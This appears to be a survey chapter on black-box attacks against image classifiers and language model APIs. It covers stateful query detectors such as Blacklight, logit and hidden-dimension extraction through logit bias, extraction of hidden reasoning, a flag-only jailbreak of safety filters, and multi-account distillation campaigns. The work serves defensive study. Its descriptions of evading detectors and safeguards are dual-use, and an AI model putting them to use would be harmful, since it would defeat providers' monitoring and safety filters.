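| Cost of a flagged query ($c^*$) | Total cost allowed | Ordinary queries this buys | Ordinary HopSkipJump | Adapted HopSkipJump |
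|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 6,700 | 2.24 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 2.77 | 2.39 |
| 100 | 150,000 | 3,000 | 4.66 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 500 | 23.72 | 12.28 |

When a flagged query counts only twice as much as an unflagged one, the adapted attack improves on its original by 5%, and one of the other three adapted attacks does slightly worse than its original. At a ratio of 1,000, all four adapted attacks change the image 38% to 57% less than their originals do. In the last row, the average change, if spread evenly over the image, falls from about 16 of the 255 brightness steps to about 8.

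These savings are in the size of the change and don't translate directly into savings in cost. The conference version of the paper, *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry* (2026), reports a change up to 40% smaller in some settings, which doesn't mean a 40% lower cost. At a ratio of 1,000, an ordinary binary search for the decision boundary costs about 2.5 times as much as the new search. But HopSkipJump spends only a small part of its queries on such searches, so replacing them alone reduced its median change only from 23.7 to 19.1, while replacing only the gradient estimate reduced it to 14.6.

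The adapted attacks also made smaller changes to the images than the redesigned HopSkipJump at cost ratios of 10,000 and 100,000, and even when only flagged queries counted toward the cost. All the attacks were untargeted and used ImageNet pictures, with the original label standing in for forbidden content. The framework adds a setting that may need tuning for each target, and it assumes that the decision boundary is nearly flat near the image.

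### Comparing a query with the account's earlier ones

A platform that penalizes flags looks at each query separately. Stateful detection compares a query with earlier ones, so it can raise an alarm even if the model gives every image a harmless label. It relies on query attacks sending many nearly identical images, which few ordinary users do. An earlier system, PRADA, had used query histories to detect model extraction. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) applied the idea to adversarial examples.

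Their detector works on one account at a time:

1. A neural network turns each image into a list of 256 numbers, trained so that images that look alike get similar lists. A slightly rotated or shifted copy of the elephant photograph should end up close to the original.
2. The detector measures how far the new list is from the 50 most similar ones in the account's history and takes the average.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm, and the service can close the account.

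They set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would raise an alarm if someone sent them all in random order. They ran two targeted label-only attacks with a perturbation limit of 0.05. Both succeeded on every image, but the Boundary Attack set off an average of 288 alarms in 14,720 queries, and the label-only version of NES set off 6,377 in 325,200.

The detector raised one alarm for every 51 queries against each of the two unmodified attacks. It can't raise them any faster, because it clears the account's history after each alarm and needs 50 earlier images to compare with a new one.

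If the service closes an account at each alarm, the number of alarms is also the number of accounts the attacker needs. Chen and colleagues assume that opening each account carries some practical burden, such as providing a valid credit card or phone number. Google then charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries, so 51 queries cost less than eight cents. If an account costs more than that, the attacker spends more on accounts than on queries. The Boundary Attack's queries would cost about $22 per image, and 288 accounts at a dollar each would add $288.

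Stateful detection, which looks for similar queries, may also reduce the benefit of redesigned attacks. Replacing one flagged query with a thousand unflagged ones reduces the penalties for forbidden content, but the extra queries are still variations on one picture. Debenedetti and colleagues left stateful detection out of their cost formula because they wanted to model the simpler monitoring they expect any security system to have.

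The histories take up little space. At 16 bits per number, the record of each image takes 512 bytes. Someone who used Google Cloud Vision at its limit of 1,800 images a minute for 100 hours would send 10.8 million images, and their history would fill 5.5 gigabytes. At Google's 2019 cloud storage price, storing it would have cost the service at most 14 cents a month. The service doesn't need to keep the images themselves, which reduces the risk to users' privacy.

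False alarms are a bigger problem than storage. If one harmless image in 1,000 raises an alarm and the alarms are independent, a customer who sends 1,000 images has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm. A customer at Google's limit would send that many in 34 seconds. Closing accounts at the first alarm would shut out many of the service's heaviest users, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a lower false-alarm rate.

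The detector also can't detect a transfer attack that makes no queries before the final one. To defend against such attacks, Chen and colleagues trained the classifier on adversarial examples made with other models. This reduced the success rate of one simple transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the classifier's error rate on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%. In all of their main tests, the attacker received only labels, and they had some evidence that a service that returns scores would be harder to protect.

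### Fingerprints shared across accounts

A history kept separately for each account misses similarities between images from different accounts. An attacker with enough accounts can switch to a new one after each ban and still use everything learned so far. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) cites studies in which online attackers commonly controlled many accounts. The Blacklight system therefore compares every query with all recent queries to the service, whichever account sent them.

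Comparing whole images would be too slow. In the Blacklight paper's test, it took 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet picture with a million earlier ones. Blacklight gives each image a short fingerprint. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear, and cuts the image into overlapping runs of 20 or 50 values. A hash function turns each run into a number that reveals nothing useful about the run. Blacklight keeps 50 of these numbers as the fingerprint. If a new image shares more than 25 of them with an earlier image, Blacklight treats the new one as part of an attack.

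Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on classifiers for handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It detected every attack before it succeeded, usually after an average of 2 to 7 queries. Detecting the Boundary Attack took an average of 19 to 48 queries because that attack starts from a different picture and approaches the original slowly. The false alarm rate on the datasets' ordinary test images stayed below 0.1%.

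Blacklight rejects each suspicious query without closing the account, so a false alarm means only one rejected image for an honest user. Rejection stops an attack only if the system catches nearly all of the attack's queries, since the attacker can still learn from the rest. Blacklight caught at least 95% of the queries for four of the attacks tested and between 62% and 95% for the Boundary Attack. With rejection in place, none of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries.

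The next table compares it with the detector by Chen and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with both systems rejecting the queries they detect.

| Attack | Queries detected, per-account detector | Queries detected, Blacklight | Attack success, per-account detector | Attack success, Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES with scores | 1.8% | 98.4% | 97% | 0% |
| NES with labels only | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
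| Boundary Attack | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

The comparison puts the older system at a disadvantage. Its detector must collect 50 images after every alarm before it can raise another, so it can catch at most one query in 51, or just under 2%. That rate is enough if the attacker loses an account with each alarm, as the designers intended, but it is useless if the service only rejects the query or if new accounts are free.

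A fingerprint of 50 numbers, each 32 bytes long, takes 1,600 bytes, about three times the size of an entry in the per-account history. According to Li and colleagues, a million queries need about 2 gigabytes, and comparing a new image with 100,000 earlier ones takes a few milliseconds. They suggest clearing the database every day or two. A single customer sending 1,800 images a minute would add about 4 gigabytes a day.

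Sharing fingerprints across accounts creates new false alarms. Identical images have identical fingerprints, so if two users upload the same popular picture, the second upload looks like an attack unless the operator makes an exception for exact copies. This problem rarely appears in test sets such as ImageNet because they consist mostly of distinct photographs.

### Harmless images that look alike

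Security cameras also send long runs of similar images, and an operator may want a classifier to check every frame. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested Blacklight on such footage, using sequences of 50 successive images. Blacklight raised alarms on all 100 sequences under its settings for CIFAR-10 and on 96 of 100 under its settings for ImageNet.

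Tuning Blacklight could remove these false alarms, but it then detected only 53 of 100 attack sequences on CIFAR-10 and 41 of 100 on ImageNet. A detector that uses only similarity has difficulty distinguishing attack sequences from benign ones that also consist of similar images.

Their own detector adds a check on the model's scores. It collects similar images much as Blacklight does. Once it has at least 15, it tracks the score of the label that the model gave to the first image. In an attack, each query depends on the results of earlier ones, so this score tends to drift in one direction. In the camera footage they used, it rose and fell without a pattern. The detector raises an alarm if a standard statistical test finds a trend. The service can run this check even if it returns only labels, because it always has the scores.

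The new detector recognized all the attack sequences in this test and raised no false alarms. In a second test, Lee and colleagues mixed attack queries with ordinary pictures and camera images in one long stream. Blacklight's false positive rate averaged 0.31 on CIFAR-10 and 0.42 on ImageNet, compared with 0.00 and 0.06 for the new detector. The paper defines this rate in one place as the share of harmless queries that raise an alarm and in another as the share of alarms that are false. Under the second definition, a rate of 0.42 could mean that a much smaller share of users is affected, so these rates can't be compared with the rate of under 0.1% that Li and colleagues report.

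Waiting for more evidence makes detection slower. The new system needed an average of 20 queries to detect an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Most of the attacks it was tested on need far more queries than that to succeed, but DPAttack succeeds within 50 queries on more than half of ImageNet images. The system used little memory in the tests, about 25 megabytes for ImageNet, partly because it keeps only a limited number of sequences and drops the oldest.

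Lee and colleagues also note that attackers who adapted their methods to stateful detection have weakened several earlier systems, including Blacklight. The score check might also flag honest users. If an elephant walks slowly towards a camera, the score for "Indian elephant" may rise steadily from frame to frame, and the sequence could look like an attack.

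## Output access and query volume in language model services

A large language model works much like a classifier with a very long list of classes. It reads a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that could come next. The service picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) report 32,000 possible tokens for LLaMA, an open model from Meta, and about 100,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4. ImageNet classifiers, by comparison, choose among 1,000 classes.

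### Log-probabilities, text and tokens

Language model services that return scores usually return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities. In early 2024, OpenAI's API returned these for the five most likely tokens at each step, which is top-k access with k = 5. A service that returns only text provides something closer to label-only access, with each token in the text serving as a label.

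The text still reveals much more than a single label. A label from 1,000 classes carries at most 10 bits, while a 500-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could carry up to about 8,300. The actual amount is far lower because ordinary text is predictable. But someone training a rival model can use every token as an example of what the target would write next, so a long answer is much more useful to them than a label.

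An attacker can also estimate the missing probabilities from text. If a service chooses each token at random, in proportion to its probability, the attacker can repeat a prompt and count how often a token appears. For a token with a true probability of 0.3, 100 repeats give an estimate that is typically off by about 0.05, but a token with a probability of one in a million would almost certainly not appear in those 100 repeats.

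Some attackers see even less than text. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues found that an automated attack could get past the strongest safety filters used in industry, using only information about whether the filter had flagged each exchange.

Most language model services charge by the token, so a query's price depends on the lengths of the prompt and the reply. If a service charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a 10-token prompt with a one-token reply costs $0.00003. A 2,000-token prompt with a 5,000-token reply costs $0.054, or 1,800 times as much. Carlini and colleagues therefore count both tokens and queries. The number of tokens determines the price of an attack, and the number of queries determines how long it takes, because most services limit how many queries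 a customer can send in a given time.

### How outputs reveal a model's width

Before it chooses a token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of $h$ numbers, called the hidden state. It then multiplies this list by a matrix $W$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and $h$ columns:

$$z = W\,g(p).$$

Here $g(p)$ is the hidden state for the prompt $p$, $z$ contains a logit, or raw score, for every token, and $h$ is the model's hidden dimension, or width. Companies often keep $h$ secret, partly because it gives a clue to the model's total size.

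The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension $h$, so the model can produce only a small share of all possible lists of logits. A toy model with four tokens and $h = 2$ illustrates this. Let the rows of $W$ be $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$.

| Prompt | Hidden state | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
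| C | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The attacker sees only the four logits in each row, not the hidden states. Row C equals twice row A plus row B. A fourth prompt would also give a combination of A and B, because the two numbers in the hidden state determine the whole row. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a combination of the others. Here the rank is 2, the same as the hidden dimension.

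An attacker can therefore send random prompts and collect their logits as rows of a matrix until new rows stop adding to its rank. In a real model, rounding errors keep any row from being an exact combination of the others, so Carlini and colleagues compute the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the rows vary in each independent direction. These values drop sharply after the last genuine direction. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the attack gave an estimate of 2,047.

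In tests on six open models, the attack's one large error was on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions. The attack found 757, and the model turned out to use only that many.

The same rows reveal most of $W$, but the attacker recovers it only up to multiplication by an unknown $h \times h$ matrix. For example, if every entry of $W$ doubled and every hidden state halved, the logits would stay the same, so no attacker could distinguish the two models by their outputs.

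Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness and pointed out that it also lets an attacker calculate a full row of logits from part of it. In the toy model, someone who has rows A and B and learns only the first two logits of row C can calculate the other two. For a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, an attacker who has collected enough full rows needs about 4,096 logits for each new prompt, some 24 times fewer than the full row. One person can collect the initial rows and publish them, so a query count for a single attacker may overstate what later attackers need.

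### Recovering logits from five log-probabilities

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits. But OpenAI's API let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the logits of chosen tokens, for instance to stop the model from using a certain word. It accepted values between −100 and 100 for up to 300 tokens. An attacker could use the bias to push any token into the top five and read its log-probability.

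The model converts logits to log-probabilities by subtracting the same amount from all of them, so the differences between logits survive. Let $R$ be the token that ranks first without a bias, and $i$ a token that receives a bias of $B$. If $y_R$ and $y_i$ are the log-probabilities the API returns, then

$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B.$$

Suppose a bias of 20 lifts token $i$ to first place with a log-probability of almost 0, while $R$ falls to −13. Without the bias, the log-probability of $R$ exceeds that of token $i$ by −13 − 0 + 20 = 7. Each query can measure four tokens, because $R$ must take one of the five places. These differences are enough for the rank calculation.

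Carlini and colleagues also found a way to get more logits from each query. They bias one token so strongly that the model keeps repeating it, and give four others a slightly smaller bias. Each repetition lengthens the text, creating a new prompt for which the API reports four more values. With 20 repetitions, a query yields 80 logits. The service added about seven tokens of overhead to each gpt-3.5-turbo query, so the attacker would pay for 0.35 tokens per logit, compared with 2.25 if the query produced a single output token.

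OpenAI permitted tests on five of its models and confirmed the sizes the attack found. The table shows what the attack cost.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Unpublished | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
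| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Unpublished | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finding a hidden dimension of 1,024 takes the logits of at least 1,024 tokens for at least 1,024 prompts. That is about a million logits, or 262,000 queries if each query returns four. Carlini and colleagues report using fewer than 2 million queries for ada, at a total cost of $1. Two million queries would be an enormous budget for an image attack, and labelling that many images would cost $3,000 at Google's 2025 price.

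Finlayson and colleagues estimated the size of gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000. They collected outputs for nearly 6,000 prompts and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true hidden dimension was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and a few hundred faulty outputs would inflate the count. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters. Carlini and colleagues obtained exact figures for two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, but OpenAI asked them not to publish these, so their work does not publicly confirm the guess of 4,096.

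OpenAI's API also unintentionally made the task harder, because the same query did not always give the same output. Finlayson and colleagues treated the service as several slightly different copies of the model. An attacker can identify which copy answered from the gap between the two most likely tokens, provided neither has a bias. They estimated that, with four copies, collecting one full row would take about 133,000 queries instead of 25,000.

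The last layer is a small part of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers and no immediate practical consequences of learning the last one. Finlayson and colleagues add that knowing the model's width would not help a competitor improve its own model. The results matter more for showing how much an API reveals, since providers had meant to keep these numbers secret.

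### Extraction without log-probabilities

If a service hides its log-probabilities but still accepts a logit bias, an attacker can use binary search to find how far each token's logit is below the top token's. Suppose the top token leads another by 3.2. Adding a bias of 4 to the other token puts it first, 2 and 3 don't, and 3.5 does, so the gap is between 3 and 3.5. Label-only attacks on images also use binary search to locate the decision boundary, but the distance they measure depends on everything the network does to the image. A logit bias changes one score by a known amount, so the attacker can measure the gap between two scores directly.

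The next table gives the results of the best methods Carlini and colleagues found for three kinds of access. In the second row, the only biases allowed are 0 and −1.

| What the attacker sees | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of the top five tokens | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Log-probability of the top token | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Only the top token | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Hiding the log-probabilities means an attacker needs about 15 times as many queries. At that rate, finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would cost about $3,000 instead of $200. The higher price might deter a student but not a rival company.

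Finlayson and colleagues give a higher estimate for an older binary search method. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, they estimate that collecting enough full rows to describe all its outputs would cost $512 with log-probabilities and $16,384 without. The second figure assumes eight queries per token, which would be enough if each query narrowed the range by a factor of ten. A yes-or-no answer only halves the range, so the precision they specify takes about 27 queries per token and would cost closer to $54,000. The method that needs 3.7 queries per logit would cost about $7,600, but the logits would be less precise.

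### How providers changed their APIs

OpenAI customers could once combine two options to get the log-probabilities at every position in a prompt, so a single long query revealed the outputs for many shorter ones. In 2023, OpenAI stopped allowing the combination but kept each option available separately.

After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. Their paper proposes a compromise in which customers could use logit bias or see log-probabilities, but not both in the same query. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the high cost of attacks without log-probabilities. They considered this protection weak because publishing a set of full rows of output probabilities would lower the cost for every later attacker.

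Removing logit bias altogether would be more effective. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. But customers use logit bias to block unwanted words and control the form of the text. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of these uses. They also warn that other settings, such as the temperature, could leak logits if customers could set them to any value.

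A provider can also mislead the attacker about the model's width. Carlini and colleagues added dimensions of random noise to the smallest GPT-2, which made its width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768. The noise was too weak to affect the model's predictions much. Another proposal is to cap the number of biased queries per prompt, since the attack needs many of them. To enforce the cap, the provider would have to pool queries from all accounts, which raises the same privacy problem as shared stateful detection.

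Honest customers also have reason to want these outputs. Finlayson and colleagues showed that the set of outputs a model can produce works as a signature. If a model's logits change but still fit the old signature, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or updated only part of the model. A customer can also use the signature to check whether a company is selling someone else's open model as its own. Hiding the outputs protects the provider's secrets but makes these checks harder.

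### Reasoning text that users don't see

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This reasoning text can be much longer than the answer, and it is valuable to competitors because a model trained on it can learn how to work through a problem as well as what to conclude. Google and Anthropic usually show users a summary instead of the full text. The summary gives partial access to output the service has already computed, much as a label gives partial access to a classifier's scores.

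Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign in which attackers used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Google's Gemini models output their full reasoning in the user's own language. The breadth of the questions suggested that the attackers wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. The group says Google's systems recognized the attack in real time and protected the reasoning text.

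Anthropic's summaries gave less complete protection. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian-language article *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, reports that attackers got Claude models to reveal their reasoning directly, in one case by presenting the request as a translation task.

Other attackers worked without the original reasoning text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts from the Chinese lab DeepSeek that asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. This reasoning may differ from the steps the model actually took, but it can still serve as training material, so customers can obtain a substitute even when a service hides the original.

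### Copying models through millions of queries

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. AI companies distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but they forbid competitors from training on their models' outputs. In 2026, several AI companies published details of what they considered large-scale copying.

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. The labs concentrated on the abilities Anthropic considers most distinctive, such as coding and using software tools.

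OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek that month. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI told a US House committee that it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" for getting around its defences.

The volumes Anthropic reported grew over the year. In June, the company told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, according to WDEZ, it attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges that took place between May and July. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't simply be added.

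Сизов reports almost 200 million exchanges across five campaigns in the September disclosures. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* attributes more than 23 million of these to Moonshot and reports that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
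| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 |
| Alibaba, April to June | 29 million | 25,000 | 1,160 |
| Moonshot, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 |

In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made the same accusation more broadly in a joint advisory on what they called industrial-scale distillation. According to MeriTalk, the agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The targets included Claude and models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

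All these volumes far exceed the query budgets in research on adversarial examples. With a cap of 10,000 queries per image, 151 million queries would be enough to attack 15,100 images. The volumes are closer to the budgets for extraction. DisGUIDE needs at least 4 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that extracting the last layer of a gpt-3.5-turbo model would take up to 400 million.

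Those 400 million queries would have cost $2,000 for the cheaper version of the model because nearly all of them were very short. The exchanges in the copying campaigns were probably much longer. If each had 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, it would cost $0.012 at the example prices of $2 and $10 per million tokens. At that rate, 151 million of them would cost about $1.8 million, or about 900 times as much as the 400 million queries.

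The query rate was less unusual. Over three full months, 151 million exchanges average about 19 a second, while Google's default limit for image labelling allows a single customer 30 a second. The labs used many accounts for other reasons. Anthropic did not sell commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the labs bought it from resellers. Spreading the traffic across accounts also made it harder to detect and meant that banning any one account did little damage.

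The counts come from the companies that say they were the victims. Anthropic uses them to argue for US controls on chip exports, so it has an interest in how serious they appear. The counts may also include traffic that had nothing to do with training. The Next Web reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot passed its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. Moonshot could have kept those answers as training data, but it would have needed some of them to serve its customers anyway. The counts also don't show how much the rival models improved, or whether a tenth of the exchanges would have been enough.

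### How the companies found the accounts

Anthropic says that a single prompt from these campaigns, such as a request to act as an expert data analyst and explain the reasoning fully, may look harmless. The pattern becomes clear when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The company looks for such patterns with classifiers and tools that detect coordination between accounts. It linked accounts to particular labs using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic.

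Looking at each account separately would have revealed much less. In the ten-day Moonshot case, accounts sent an average of 56 requests each, fewer than six a day. That is barely enough to fill the history that the per-account detector by Chen and colleagues needs. Requests from Moonshot's customers would also have varied as widely as the customers' questions, with little of the similarity that such a detector relies on.

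The resellers made detection even harder. One of their networks ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the labs' queries with those of unrelated customers, and replaced each account that Anthropic banned.

Detection sometimes came early enough to be useful. Anthropic discovered the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A provider that takes weeks to identify such a campaign may therefore react only after the attacker has collected its newest model's most valuable outputs.

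Google and Anthropic are also trying to make their models' outputs less useful for training other models. Google says its defences can make a model trained on Gemini's answers perform worse. Anthropic wants to achieve this without making Claude worse for legitimate customers. Image services that distort their scores also risk making the service worse for customers, but they can leave the label unchanged. Customers of a language model pay for the text, so they might notice any change large enough to spoil it for training.

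Banning accounts works only if attackers find it hard to return. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. The platform also sent queries through a service that retains no customer data, which hid their content from Anthropic. A provider can't compare a query with earlier ones if it has no record of them.
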